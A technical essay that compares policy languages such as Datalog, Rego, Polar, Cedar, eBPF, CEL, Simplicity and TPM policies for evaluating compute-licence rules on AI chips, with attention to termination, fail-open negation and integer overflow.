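In Datalog, `not revoked(C)` holds if the evaluator fails to derive `revoked(C)`. This is negation as failure, and it treats anything absent from the facts as false. Oso's *Polar Rules and Facts*, part of the manual for the company's policy language Polar, recommends this pattern for banning users:

```
allow(actor: Actor, action: String, resource: Resource) if
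  has_permission(actor, action, resource) and
  not is_banned(actor);
```

Any matching `is_banned` fact blocks access, but if the fact never arrives, the user gets in. An online service can usually rely on its own database to hold the bans. On an AI chip, the message that revokes a licence may have to pass through the owner's network, and the owner can drop it.

A policy without negation cannot fail open in this way, because removing a fact never adds a conclusion. Aggregates with an upper limit can, since an owner who deletes entries from a compute log lowers the total. To use negation safely, the policy also has to require evidence that the list is complete:

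`allow(C) if licence(C) and fresh(L) and not listed(L, C)`

Here L is a revocation list that an authority has signed as a whole. The predicate `fresh` is primitive, meaning that the policy names it but trusted code outside the policy language evaluates it, by checking the list's signature and date. The chip will not run if the owner withholds the list, because no L is fresh, or if the owner deletes an entry, because the signature check fails. If lists expire after seven days, a revoked chip could still run for up to a week, and every chip would shut down within a week if the authority stopped publishing lists.

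Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, has some less obvious cases. If a field is missing from a request, its value is undefined, and comparisons with an undefined value are undefined too. These two rules give the same decision whenever the field `revoked` is either true or false:

```
allow if input.revoked != true
allow if not input.revoked
```

If the field is missing, the first rule does not apply and the second allows the request. A reviewer could easily think the two rules express the same condition.

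Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* includes another example, in which a rule denies requests from locations outside an approved list and puts the username in the error message. If the username is missing, an older function for formatting text returns nothing and the rule fails to deny the request, even though the username has no bearing on whether the location is approved. A system that allows whatever it does not explicitly deny would then let the request through. In Rego, an `every` condition is also true for an empty list, so a rule that every chip in a cluster must have a licence would pass if the list of chips arrived empty.

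### From Binder to Biscuit

Binder, which John DeTreville published in 2002, adapted Datalog to systems with no central authority. A certificate signed by a ministry enters the evaluator as a fact with the ministry's name attached, such as `ministry says licence(chip12)`. Each device has rules about whose statements it accepts on which subjects. RT, which Ninghui Li, John Mitchell and William Winsborough presented the same year, is a family of languages for defining roles. A ministry can define its licensors as whoever the inspectorate names, and RT translates such definitions into Datalog.

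SecPAL, which Moritz Becker, Cédric Fournet and Andrew Gordon introduced in 2007, made the statements look more like English. A ministry can declare that the inspectorate "can say" that a chip is licensed, and can choose whether the inspectorate may pass that authority on. SecPAL also translates into Datalog, with added conditions on values such as dates. It restricts those conditions so that evaluation always ends, and allows negation only in the final query so that no statement depends on another statement's absence.

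Biscuit applies these ideas to access tokens, small signed files that a user presents to a service. The holder can add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that an earlier design, Macaroons, stored restrictions as plain bytes, so each application had to invent its own way to encode and test them. Biscuit's developers chose a Datalog-based language because it could also represent roles, delegation and hierarchies. With such a token, a chip's owner could take a licence for a whole cluster and give a tenant a version that covers only two machines.

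Biscuit's developers describe its language on the Rust documentation site Docs.rs as a modified Datalog with constraints on data. They add limits on evaluation to Datalog's termination guarantee. According to Hackage's *Auth Biscuit Datalog Executor*, the Haskell version aborts if evaluation takes too long, generates too many facts or needs too many rounds. The Rust version also has limits, according to Docs.rs' *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*. These limits are sensible because someone other than the service's operator can write some of the rules, and evaluation is exponential in the worst case. A limit on facts or rounds can be the same for two guarantee processors, but a limit in seconds could stop the slower one and not the faster one.

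### Rego without recursion, Polar without new values

An evaluator runs forever only if it keeps deriving new facts, which requires both recursion and a way to create new values. Designers can ensure termination by removing either one. RelationalAI's *Recursion* describes Rel, a relational language whose developers wanted full generality, and calls recursion a key ingredient in making it Turing-complete.

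Rego has arithmetic and text operations but no recursion. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that this is because evaluation "should be known to terminate". The compiler rejects any rule that refers to itself, directly or through other rules, so it would reject the delegation policy at the start of this section. Policy writers can instead call `graph.reachable`, a built-in function that follows links from a starting point. Open Policy Agent notes that a common class of recursive rules reduces to graph reachability. The recursion then runs in built-in code, which approvers have to trust but do not have to reread with every policy.

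The claim about termination seems right for the rules themselves. Rego policies can still have side effects, however, because another built-in function, `http.send`, sends requests over the network. How long a request takes depends on another computer, and a policy could use one to report a chip's activity to an outsider. A version of Rego for a guarantee processor would have to leave out `http.send`.

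Polar makes the opposite choice in its cloud version, where rules can be recursive but cannot join strings or add numbers. Evaluation therefore never creates a value that was not in the policy, the facts or the request. Oso uses the limit of *MN*ᴷ + 1 rounds to prove that Polar always terminates and is therefore not Turing-complete. Oso wants the restriction because applications wait for its answer before showing a page, and it aims to answer each query in under five milliseconds. In a Turing-complete language, customers could accidentally write slow policies that Oso could neither detect automatically nor fix.

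The proof of termination is sound, but Oso also claims that Polar is P-complete and that its algorithm evaluates any policy in polynomial time. Polar predicates have at most five arguments, which rules out the 64-argument counter and keeps the number of rounds polynomial. A single round can still be slow. Suppose six facts list the pairs of different colours among red, green and blue, and one rule has a variable for each of 50 countries and a condition for each border. The rule applies only if three colours can colour the map with no two neighbours alike. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign the colours, and no known method is fast for all maps. Dantsin and colleagues confirm that matching one non-recursive rule against a fixed set of facts is NP-complete. Oso's claim therefore holds for a fixed policy as the facts grow. It doesn't hold for arbitrary policies unless Polar also limits the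 number of variables in a rule or fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems.

Even for a fixed policy, evaluation in polynomial time can take far longer than five milliseconds. With a thousand names, a single predicate with five arguments could have 10¹⁵ facts, and Oso's manual sets no fixed limit on how many facts a customer can store.

No algorithm can decide whether two Polar policies always reach the same decision, even if both always terminate. As part of its proof, Oso translates any context-free grammar into a Polar policy that accepts the same strings. Comparing two policies can therefore be as hard as deciding whether two context-free grammars are equivalent, which is undecidable.

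Oso's termination proof does not cover its older open-source library, which Oso still supports with critical bug fixes. Policies in that library run inside an application and can call its code directly, so whether they terminate also depends on that code.

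## Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Its designers wanted rules that real applications could use and that a program could still analyse precisely (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). They designed it for web applications, such as a document store that decides who may open a file. A guarantee processor could use the same kind of rule, since a Cedar evaluator takes a request and some facts and returns "allow" or "deny".

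### Permit and forbid

A Cedar policy consists of one or more rules. (Cedar's own documents call each rule a policy and the collection a policy set.) This policy has two:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"train",
  resource in Site::"Lyon"
) when {
  resource.licensed
};

forbid (
  principal in Group::"suspended",
  action,
  resource
);
```

Each rule begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in round brackets, limits who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and what they want to do it to (the resource). Optional conditions follow `when` or `unless`. They can test attributes of the principal, action or resource, as well as the context, which holds other data about the request, such as the time. The first rule lets anyone train on licensed chips in Lyon, and the second bars suspended operators from doing anything.

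Principals, actions and resources are entities, each with a type and a name. An entity can have parents, and `in` tests whether one entity is anywhere below another in the hierarchy. If chip 12 is in hall B and hall B is in Lyon, then chip 12 is in Lyon. The hierarchy cannot contain cycles, so it cannot represent the earlier Datalog example in which the inspectorate delegated its power back to the ministry.

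The evaluator allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. It refuses a request by default if no rule applies, and one forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. The order of the rules does not matter. Approvers can use a forbid rule as a guardrail, because nobody can undo it by adding a permit rule later. But as with negation in Datalog, an owner who withholds the fact that an operator is suspended can keep the second rule from applying.

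A separate file called a schema lists entity types, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. Cedar's validator checks a policy against the schema before anyone uses the policy. It rejects misspelt attribute names, comparisons between a number and text, and rules that read an optional attribute without first testing that it exists. According to Cedar's guide, the evaluator does not use the schema when it decides a request. On an AI chip, a recognizer would therefore have to check that the incoming facts fit the schema, or the validator's guarantees would not hold.

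### What the designers left out

Cedar has no general loops or recursion, and each condition is a single expression, so evaluation always ends. A rule can test whether something belongs to a set, but it cannot search for an entity that meets a condition, such as any chip in the cluster with an expired licence. It also cannot define new relations, as Datalog rules can. It can follow a chain of memberships only through the built-in `in` operator. In Cedar's formal semantics, each entity comes with the full set of its ancestors, so trusted code outside the policy has to work out the chains.

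Most Cedar operations take constant time. Cutler and colleagues say evaluation time is generally linear in the size of the input, but quadratic in the worst case because of set comparisons. Rules can't read files, use the network or change data. Cedar's security guide warns that the language sets no maximum size for policies or requests, so a device would have to enforce its own limits.

The version of Cedar that Cutler and colleagues described let a rule multiply a number only by a constant. Since version 3.1.2, released in March 2024, a rule can multiply any two whole numbers, such as the operations per chip and the number of chips, though Cedar's list of operators still doesn't include division. *General multiplication in Cedar*, a 2024 proposal by Cedar's developers, explains that the old limit was partly meant to make analysis easier, but that it confused users and complicated the parser.

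The original restriction affected the speed of analysis but was not needed for decidability, because Cedar's numbers have only 64 bits. The developers expect multiplying two variables to take little longer to analyse than multiplying by an arbitrary constant, but they acknowledge that some products will be slow. They also note that the change rules out making whole numbers of unlimited size Cedar's default.

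The new version can also evaluate some old rules differently. Suppose a rule multiplies two large constants by a variable whose value is zero. The old parser moved the variable to the front, so the product was zero at every step. The new one multiplies the constants first, and their product can exceed the 64-bit range and cause an error. The developers consider this very unlikely in practice. But on a chip with two guarantee processors, both would need to run the same version of Cedar to ensure that their decisions match.

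### From a policy to a formula

To analyse a policy, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates it into a logical formula for an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether any values, such as numbers, strings or sets, can make a formula true.

Suppose the old policy permits training on any chip in France, and the new one permits it only on licensed chips in Lyon:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"train", resource in Site::"France");
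```

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"train", resource in Site::"Lyon")
when { resource.licensed };
```

Approvers want to know whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused. Let *c* be the chip in the request, *A*(*x*) the set of sites above *x* in the hierarchy, and *L*(*c*) the statement that the chip has a licence. The compiler treats all of these as unknowns. A request that only the new policy allows would satisfy

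Lyon ∈ *A*(*c*) ∧ *L*(*c*) ∧ France ∉ *A*(*c*)

The solver immediately finds an answer: a licensed chip whose only site is Lyon. Neither policy contains the fact that Lyon is in France, and the analysis covers every set of facts that fits the schema, including those where Lyon is outside France. To rule this case out, the author can add the condition `Site::"Lyon" in Site::"France"` to the new rule, which adds France ∈ *A*(Lyon) to the formula.

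The solver could still propose that the chip is in Lyon and Lyon is in France, but the chip is not in France. No real hierarchy allows this, so the formula also has to say how hierarchies work. The obvious way is to require, for all entities *x* and *y*:

*y* ∈ *A*(*x*) ⟹ *A*(*y*) ⊆ *A*(*x*)

*x* ∉ *A*(*x*)

The first line requires everything above *y* to also be above anything in *y*, and the second excludes cycles. But the quantifier "for all" ranges here over an unlimited number of possible entities. Cutler and colleagues explain that such quantifiers make the encoding undecidable, so the solver may time out or return "unknown".

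Their solution relies on the absence of loops. Without loops, an expression can reach only a finite set of entities, which they call its footprint, and it is enough for the hierarchy to behave correctly on those. Apart from the action, the footprint in this example contains the chip, Lyon and France. The compiler writes out the constraints for these entities individually. The important one is

Lyon ∈ *A*(*c*) ⟹ *A*(Lyon) ⊆ *A*(*c*)

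The chip is in Lyon, so everything above Lyon, including France, is also above the chip. This contradicts France ∉ *A*(*c*), so no choice of values can satisfy the whole formula. The new policy therefore allows nothing that the old one refused.

The full translation also covers errors. Every expression becomes either `some` value or `none`, where `none` means evaluation failed. Whole numbers become strings of 64 bits, so the formula reproduces Cedar's arithmetic exactly, including when it overflows.

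### The 2024 measurements

To test Cedar's speed, Cutler and colleagues compared it with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source system that derives permissions from relationships such as ownership. They wrote rules in all three languages for an application modelled on Google Drive, one modelled on GitHub, and a to-do list called TinyTodo. For each application and each size of data, they generated 200 random datasets with 500 requests each. They timed only the decision, with everything already in memory, and checked that all three systems gave the same answers.

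The table shows how many times faster Cedar was, based on median times averaged over all sizes.

| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 | 42.8 |

In the Google Drive example, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the number of users, groups, documents and folders grew from 5 to 50. Rego's rose from 76 to 676 microseconds.

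The choice of examples probably helped Cedar. All three applications follow chains of membership, which Rego does with a library function on each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the chains in advance. OpenFGA's developers also told them that its in-memory storage is mainly for debugging and is not optimized. For an AI chip, these differences in speed may matter little, since even 676 microseconds is negligible if the device checks a rule once at the start of a weeks-long training run.

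The same team timed policy analysis by rewriting each application's policy. They replaced each rule that covered a list of actions with several rules that covered one action each, then used the solver to check whether the two versions were equivalent. Encoding and solving the check took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They then made the versions differ by adding a new action to the schema as a child of an existing one. The original rule covered the new action because it used `in`, but the replacements used `==` and did not. Detecting the difference took about 86 milliseconds on average. These policies were small, but rules for a chip might be small too.

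The developers wrote Cedar twice, first as a model of about 1,700 lines in the proof assistant Lean and again as production code of about 15,700 lines in the programming language Rust. They proved properties of the model, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. They then used differential testing, which meant running both versions on millions of random inputs to look for differences. Cutler and colleagues credit their testing with finding nearly two dozen bugs.

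*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 bugs found by testing. Differential testing found 10, and the other 11 came from testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a rule and parsing it again produces the same rule. Work on the proofs revealed four more, including a case in which the validator, as defined in the model, would never have finished.

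Tests of printing, formatting and parsing found eight of the 21 bugs, and the parser is among the parts with no Lean model. Anyone who put Cedar on a guarantee processor would have to fill this gap, perhaps by sending policies in a simpler format with a recognizer proven correct. The proofs also apply only to the Lean model, and only testing connects that model to the Rust code that makes the decisions.

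### SymCert and Cedar Analysis

A policy analysis is sound if it never misses a violation, and complete if every violation it reports is real. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that their translation was sound and complete, but they had not finished the machine-checked proofs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework with machine-checked proofs for the whole of Cedar 4.4. The framework took 663 hours of work, and its proofs are nearly ten times as long as its code. The proofs revealed subtle bugs in the translation. The SMT solver is still part of the trusted computing base.

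SymCert also turns the solver's answers into usable examples. The solver's answer assigns ancestors to every possible entity, but the hierarchy's rules apply only to those in the footprint. In one of Torlak's examples, a category outside the footprint was its own ancestor. SymCert keeps the solver's answer for entities in the footprint, removes all ancestors from the others, and extracts a finite set of facts. Torlak proves that the result is a real case in which the policy violates the property.

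Torlak used the framework to build five analyses for an AWS service in one working day, including the proofs. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether it allows everything another policy allows, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies allow any of the same requests. On eight published example policies, a typical question took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The analyses found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the eight.

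Cedar has also gained features without losing its proofs. Adding dates and durations to SymCert took eight days, and adding tags (labels that users attach to entities) took four. Approvers who needed a new type of data in their policies could expect to do similar work.

Outsiders can run this kind of check themselves. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the open-source release of the symbolic compiler and a command-line tool that compares an old policy with a new one. The tool reports whether the new policy is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each policy allows something the other refuses. It can also find rules that have no effect.

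In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public ones. A developer splits this rule into three, including one that forbids access to private photos. The tool detects that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive, because the forbid rule also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos. Rival states could use such a tool to check a draft policy without relying on whoever wrote it, but they would still have to trust the solver and the evaluator on the chip.

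### A compute cap that fails open

Cedar's whole numbers range up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, according to its description of its data types. A cap of 10²⁶ operations is about 11 million times that maximum. Cedar's decimal numbers do not help, since their maximum is lower and rules cannot add them. Trusted code therefore has to convert the count to larger units before passing it to the evaluator. In units of 10²⁰ operations, as in the sample policy file, the cap is 1,000,000.

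Even with these units, a calculation can overflow. Suppose `used` is the computation a training run has consumed so far, according to the device, and `requested` is how much more the operator asks for. One way to write the cap is to permit all training and forbid anything over the limit:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"train", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"train", resource)
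when { context.used + context.requested > 1000000 };
```

Another is to put the limit in the permit rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"train", resource)
when { context.used + context.requested <= 1000000 };
```

If the sum exceeds the 64-bit range, the rule raises an error, and Cedar's evaluator ignores any rule that raises an error. Suppose the run has already used 600,000 units:

| Requested | Sum | Limit in a forbid rule | Limit in a permit rule |
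|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 900,000 | Allow | Allow |
| 500,000 | 1,100,000 | Deny | Deny |
| 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 | Overflow | Allow | Deny |

In the last row, the evaluator ignores the forbid rule, and the broad permit rule lets the request through. The cap therefore fails open when written as a forbid rule and fails closed when written as a permit rule. The party that the cap is supposed to restrain supplies the number, so it could enter 9 × 10³⁸ operations even though no honest operator would ask for that many. Writing `unless` with the opposite comparison in the forbid rule would not help, because the sum would still overflow.

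Putting every limit in a permit rule has a drawback too. Any single permit rule is enough to allow a request, so each one would have to repeat the cap, and somebody might later add one without it. A forbid rule avoids this problem, but its author has to make sure that it cannot raise an error:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"train", resource)
when {
  context.used < 0 || context.used > 1000000 ||
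  context.requested < 0 || context.requested > 1000000 ||
  context.used + context.requested > 1000000
};
```

The symbol `||` means "or", and Cedar stops at the first condition that is true. It reaches the addition only if both numbers are between 0 and 1,000,000, so the sum is at most 2,000,000 and cannot overflow.

A missing field can have the same effect as an overflow. The blog One Cloud Please describes a rule that forbids connections to an administrative server unless the field `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application left the field out for connections from outside that network, so the rule raised an error and the evaluator allowed them. The validator would catch this if the schema marked the field as optional.

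A guarantee processor could also guard against errors in general. Cedar's evaluator returns its decision along with a list of the rules that raised errors, so the processor could refuse any request for which a forbid rule raised an error. But a faulty forbid rule could then block legitimate work until the approvers replaced it.

### Whether policy analysis catches the overflow

Cedar's validator does not catch integer overflow. The expression `9223372036854775807 + 1` passes validation but fails during evaluation, according to Cedar's list of operators.

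The symbolic compiler does represent overflow, but approvers have to ask the right question. None of Torlak's five analyses asks directly whether a rule can raise an error. Comparing the forbid and permit versions for equivalence would reveal the fault, since they differ only when the sum overflows. If approvers had only the forbid version, they could write a test policy that allows requests nobody should be able to make:

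```
permit (principal, action == Action::"train", resource)
when { context.used >= 0 && context.requested > 1000000 };
```

They could then check whether the two policies allow any of the same requests. The analysis should return a request that overflows, because the forbid rule denies all the others.

Cedar's reference for the symbolic compiler also describes a direct check, a function that looks for an input on which a rule raises an error and returns nothing if no such input exists. Rust Digger's *cedar policy symcc*, which reproduces the documentation of the Rust version, lists it as `check_never_errors`. It should flag both short versions of the cap and pass the longer forbid rule. AWS does not mention it among the checks in its command-line tool, so approvers who used only that tool could miss the problem. They could instead run `check_never_errors` on every forbid rule and refuse to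 sign any policy that fails.

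## Bounded loops and fixed lists of checks

Cedar has no general loops. Some other languages allow loops but require each one to have a limit that a checker can confirm before the program runs. A stricter approach gives policy authors only a fixed list of checks, such as "this counter is at most 100", which they combine with "and" and "or". Linux has used bounded loops since 2019, and security chips have used fixed checks for more than a decade.

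### How Linux came to allow loops

In 1992 Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson described the Berkeley Packet Filter, or BPF. It lets a program tell the operating system which network packets it wants by supplying a small filter that runs on every packet. This filter keeps only packets that use IPv4, the older of the two main internet protocols:

```
1. load the two bytes at position 12
2. if they equal 0x0800, continue; otherwise skip one instruction
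3. keep the packet
4. drop the packet
```

A jump skips a set number of instructions. The number cannot be negative, so no instruction can run twice. Linux limits a filter to 4,096 instructions, so it can run for at most 4,096 steps. The kernel, the core of the operating system, mainly has to check that every jump lands inside the program, because a huge skip could otherwise wrap around to an earlier instruction.

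In 2014 Linux introduced extended BPF, or eBPF. *BPF ISA* (2024), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes it as a way to run untrusted programs in a privileged context such as a kernel. Companies use it to route traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. Before a program runs, the kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through it and tracks which values each register could hold. The verifier must establish that the program never accesses forbidden memory and always stops.

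| Linux version | Loops allowed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classic BPF | None | 4,096 instructions |
| 3.18 (2014), eBPF | None | 4,096 instructions |
| 5.2 (2019) | None | The verifier examines at most 1 million instructions |
| 5.3 (2019) | Loops that the verifier can follow to the end | The same 1 million |
| 5.17 (2022) | Also loops inside a helper function | About 8 million passes per call |

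The ban on loops made ordinary programs awkward to write. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* explains that programmers could have the compiler unroll a simple loop, writing out its body once for every pass, but this was risky when the number of passes came from the packet. Corbet (2021), in *A different approach to BPF loops*, calls manual unrolling tiresome for short loops and impractical for long ones.

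The one-million limit applies to all the instructions the verifier examines across every path, so a short program can exceed it. Twenty either-or branches in a row give 1,048,576 paths, too many unless the verifier can merge some of them. *Did you know?* (2023) notes that most programs never reach the limit, but that the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier. The kernel still limits programs from users without special privileges to 4,096 instructions.

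Since kernel version 5.3, the verifier has accepted a loop if it can simulate every pass. In a discussion on the news site LWN, *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, massimiliano (2019) suggested that the verifier might run forever. Another reader replied with the line of kernel code that stops it after a million instructions. The verifier therefore always finishes, but it rejects some safe programs. It would almost certainly reject the earlier weekday rule, which subtracts seven from the day number until less than seven is left. The day number is not available when the verifier runs, so it would have to simulate the loop for every possible value.

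Long simulations also made verification slow. Joanne Koong proposed a helper function, `bpf_loop`, that takes the loop's body and a maximum number of passes. Trusted kernel code then runs the loop, so the verifier no longer has to simulate each pass. Corbet reports that the change cut one program's verification time from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

The helper guarantees that a loop will end, but doesn't usefully limit how long it runs. According to *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*, the helper's passes do not count towards the million-instruction limit. If one such loop contains another and both run for the maximum number of passes, the inner body runs about 7 × 10¹³ times, which takes almost 20 hours at a billion passes a second. Corbet expected the worst-case instruction count and a limit on stack depth to prevent programs that run nearly forever, but a policy evaluator would need a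 much lower limit on running time.

Each time, the kernel's developers relaxed a restriction because it excluded useful programs or made them slow to check. They still require programs to terminate, but proving that they do now takes many thousands of lines of verifier code, whereas classic BPF needed only a simple check on jumps. That code is part of the trusted computing base. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used a bug in how the verifier tracked 32-bit values to take control of a Linux machine.

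A guarantee processor could probably keep the original ban on backward jumps, because a loop that checks seven keys is easy to unroll. With an eBPF-style verifier, no grammar would define the set of acceptable programs. A program would be acceptable if a particular version of the verifier could finish checking it, so one guarantee processor could accept a policy that another, with a different version, rejects.

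### Cost budgets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running applications on clusters of computers, lets administrators write rules in the Common Expression Language, or CEL. Google developed CEL for short conditions inside other software. It has no general loops and no side effects, but it can apply a test to every item in a list. This rule requires all the keys in a policy to differ:

`self.keys.all(k, self.keys.exists_one(j, j == k))`

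A nested loop over a list of keys goes through the list once for each key, so seven keys require at most 49 comparisons. A thousand keys would require up to a million, and one more level of nesting would raise that to a billion.

Kubernetes therefore assigns each operation a number of units for the computation it takes. When an administrator adds a validation rule to a data format, Kubernetes estimates the most computation the rule could need, based on the maximum sizes the format declares, and rejects the rule if the estimate exceeds 10 million units. If the format declares no maximum for a list, Kubernetes assumes the longest list that fits in a 3-megabyte request. That could be about a million short strings, so the rule above could need 10¹² comparisons, and Kubernetes would reject it. If the format declares a maximum of seven keys, the same rule passes easily.

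Kubernetes also measures how much computation a rule uses as it runs. It stops a single evaluation after a million units, or roughly a tenth of a second, and limits all the rules for one object to a total of 10 million. Because the limit on the estimate is higher than the limit on one evaluation, a rule estimated at five million units could pass the first check and later stop without an answer. Designers of a guarantee processor could avoid this by refusing every policy whose worst case exceeds the running limit. Approvers would then learn that a rule might exceed the limit when they tried to install it, rather than months later, when a list had grown.

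Whoever writes a rule for admitting requests to the cluster also chooses what happens after an error. `Fail` refuses the request, and `Ignore` lets it through. On an AI chip, `Ignore` would let an operator evade a rule by submitting data that makes it take too much computation to evaluate.

### Simplicity

Computers on a blockchain also need to determine how much computation a program requires before running it, since thousands of them may repeat the calculation. In 2017, Russell O'Connor introduced Simplicity, a language for writing the conditions under which someone may spend money on a blockchain. Blockstream, the company that develops Simplicity, launched it on its Liquid network in 2025.

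Every Simplicity value has a fixed maximum size, and the core language has nine basic operations. One runs two programs in sequence, another pairs the results of two programs, and another uses a bit to choose which of two programs to run. There are no loops or recursion, so to repeat a step seven times, an author lists it seven times. These operations can still express any function whose inputs and outputs have fixed sizes, including SHA-256, a standard hash function.

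Programs can nonetheless take a very long time, because an author can define a piece of code once and use it repeatedly. Let *f*₀ be a program that adds one to a 64-bit number, and define

*f*₁ = *f*₀ then *f*₀

*f*₂ = *f*₁ then *f*₁

and so on to *f*₆₄. This takes only 65 definitions, but *f*₆₄ adds one 2⁶⁴ times, about as many steps as the 64-argument counter in Datalog. A checker can detect this quickly. It calculates the cost of *f*₀, doubles it for *f*₁, and continues upwards without running anything. The network rejects a program if its cost bound exceeds an allowance based on the transaction's size.

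Computing SHA-256 from single-bit operations would be slow, so computers on the network recognize common pieces of Simplicity code and run fast versions written in C, which O'Connor calls jets. A jet resembles a primitive predicate, because trusted code outside the language does the computation. But every jet also has a definition in Simplicity, so somebody can try to prove that the C code computes the same function. A guarantee processor's designers could require a similar definition for each primitive predicate that computes something from the facts. Such a definition would not help with predicates that measure the outside world, such as a test of whether the enclosure is intact.

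Whether two Simplicity programs are equivalent is decidable in principle, because all values are finite. But an SMT solver has less structure to work with in Simplicity's bit-level code than in a Cedar policy.

### Loops in deployed smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, often one that holds and transfers money. *Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (2023) classifies 54 percent of the languages it surveys as Turing-complete, including Solidity, the main language on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for each step a contract runs, and stops the contract when the payment runs out.

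Jansen and co-authors investigated whether contracts need this much expressive power. According to HackerNoon's *Should smart contracts be non turing complete*, they downloaded 53,575 contracts and sorted them by the features that control the order of execution:

| Feature | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| For-loops | 24.8% |
| Recursion | 3.6% |
| Other constructs that usually demand a Turing-complete language | 6.9% |
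| Total | 35.3% |

Rautenberg and Rezabek (2022), in *A Case Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, report that at most 35.36 percent of contracts need a Turing-complete language. HackerNoon uses 6.9 percent instead. The true share could be lower still, because a programmer may use a general loop where a bounded one would do. Rautenberg and Rezabek also caution that the number of contracts with a feature doesn't measure how important those contracts are, since many simpler contracts may depend on them.

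*Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* (2018) found some form of iteration in 23 percent of 27,341 smart contracts. In *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts*, Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020) found loops in about one in five of 22,685 contracts. Loops were much more common in long contracts, appearing in about four in five of those with 500 to 1,000 lines and in almost all of those above 1,000 lines. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how often the most complicated contracts use loops.

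Most of the loops were simple. Mariano and colleagues report that the median loop body had two lines, 88 percent of loops involved collections such as lists, and under 5 percent contained another loop. They designed a small language with operations such as "change every item" and "add up the items". Their tool could use this language to summarize at least 56 percent of the loops they tested, and 81 percent of those summaries were exactly equivalent to the original loops. However, only 18 percent of loops had a constant limit in the code. The rest would need a declared maximum for each list, as in Kubernetes, before a checker could bound how much computation they use.

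This suggests that a language with bounded loops over lists would be enough for most contracts, and probably for most policies of similar complexity. The argument that such a language would also have made contracts safer is weaker. Rautenberg and Rezabek, like HackerNoon, blame Solidity's Turing-completeness for the 2016 attack on TheDAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. TheDAO sent money to an investor before recording the withdrawal, so the attacker's contract could respond to each payment by requesting another while the recorded balance was unchanged.

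*Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* notes that TheDAO's own code used no loops or recursion. The code ran repeatedly because it called another contract, which called it back. Banning only loops would not have prevented this, but banning calls to outside code in the middle of a decision would have. This is a reason for designers of policy evaluators to care about side effects at least as much as loops.

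### A policy folded into one hash

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip that stores cryptographic keys and controls their use. Windows 11 requires a TPM that meets version 2.0 of the standard, which the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, published in 2014. Each key can have an authorization policy built from a fixed list of checks. The TPM can compare a stored counter or its internal clock with a constant, verify a signature, or confirm which software the computer has started.

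The chip does not need to store the policy itself, only a hash of it. Suppose a key may be used while a counter is at most 100 and the clock is before time *t*, or whenever an administrator signs the request. Let H be the hash function and ‖ mean "followed by". Leaving out some details of the encoding, the policy's author calculates

*a*₁ = H(0 ‖ "counter ≤ 100")

*a*₂ = H(*a*₁ ‖ "clock < *t*")

*b* = H(0 ‖ "signed by the administrator")

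*p* = H(0 ‖ "OR" ‖ *a*₂ ‖ *b*)

The key stores only *p*, which is 32 bytes long if H is SHA-256. To use the key, a program starts a session, in which the TPM keeps a running hash that begins at zero. The program first requests the counter check. If the counter is at most 100, the TPM changes the running hash to *a*₁, and a successful clock check then changes it to *a*₂. The program then sends the OR command with *a*₂ and *b*. The TPM checks that its running hash is one of the two and replaces it with *p*. This matches the value stored with the key, so the TPM allows the program to use the key.

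In a TPM policy, "and" is a chain of checks, and "or" joins several chains. If a check fails, the TPM does not add it to the running hash. A program that skipped the clock check would need different inputs that produce the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for SHA-256.

An OR command takes at most eight alternatives, but authors can nest them. The TPM has no command for counting signatures, so a rule requiring five of seven signatures again has to list all 21 groups of five signers. Three OR commands with seven alternatives each, joined by a fourth, can hold the list. A request has to present only one branch, so the chip does little work even when the policy has many branches.

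The vocabulary excludes calculations, so a policy can compare a counter with 100 but cannot add two counters or compare one with another. A policy also cannot treat a missing signature as a reason to approve a request, which rules out the fail-open cases that negation caused in Datalog. The facts that a policy checks can still be misleading. For example, the TPM's clock advances only while the chip has power, so an owner could postpone an expiry date by switching the machine off.

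The stored hash would normally fix the policy for as long as the key exists. To allow changes, an author can use a command called PolicyAuthorize, so that the key stores a hash of an authority's public key *K*:

*p* = H(0 ‖ "authorized by" ‖ *K*)

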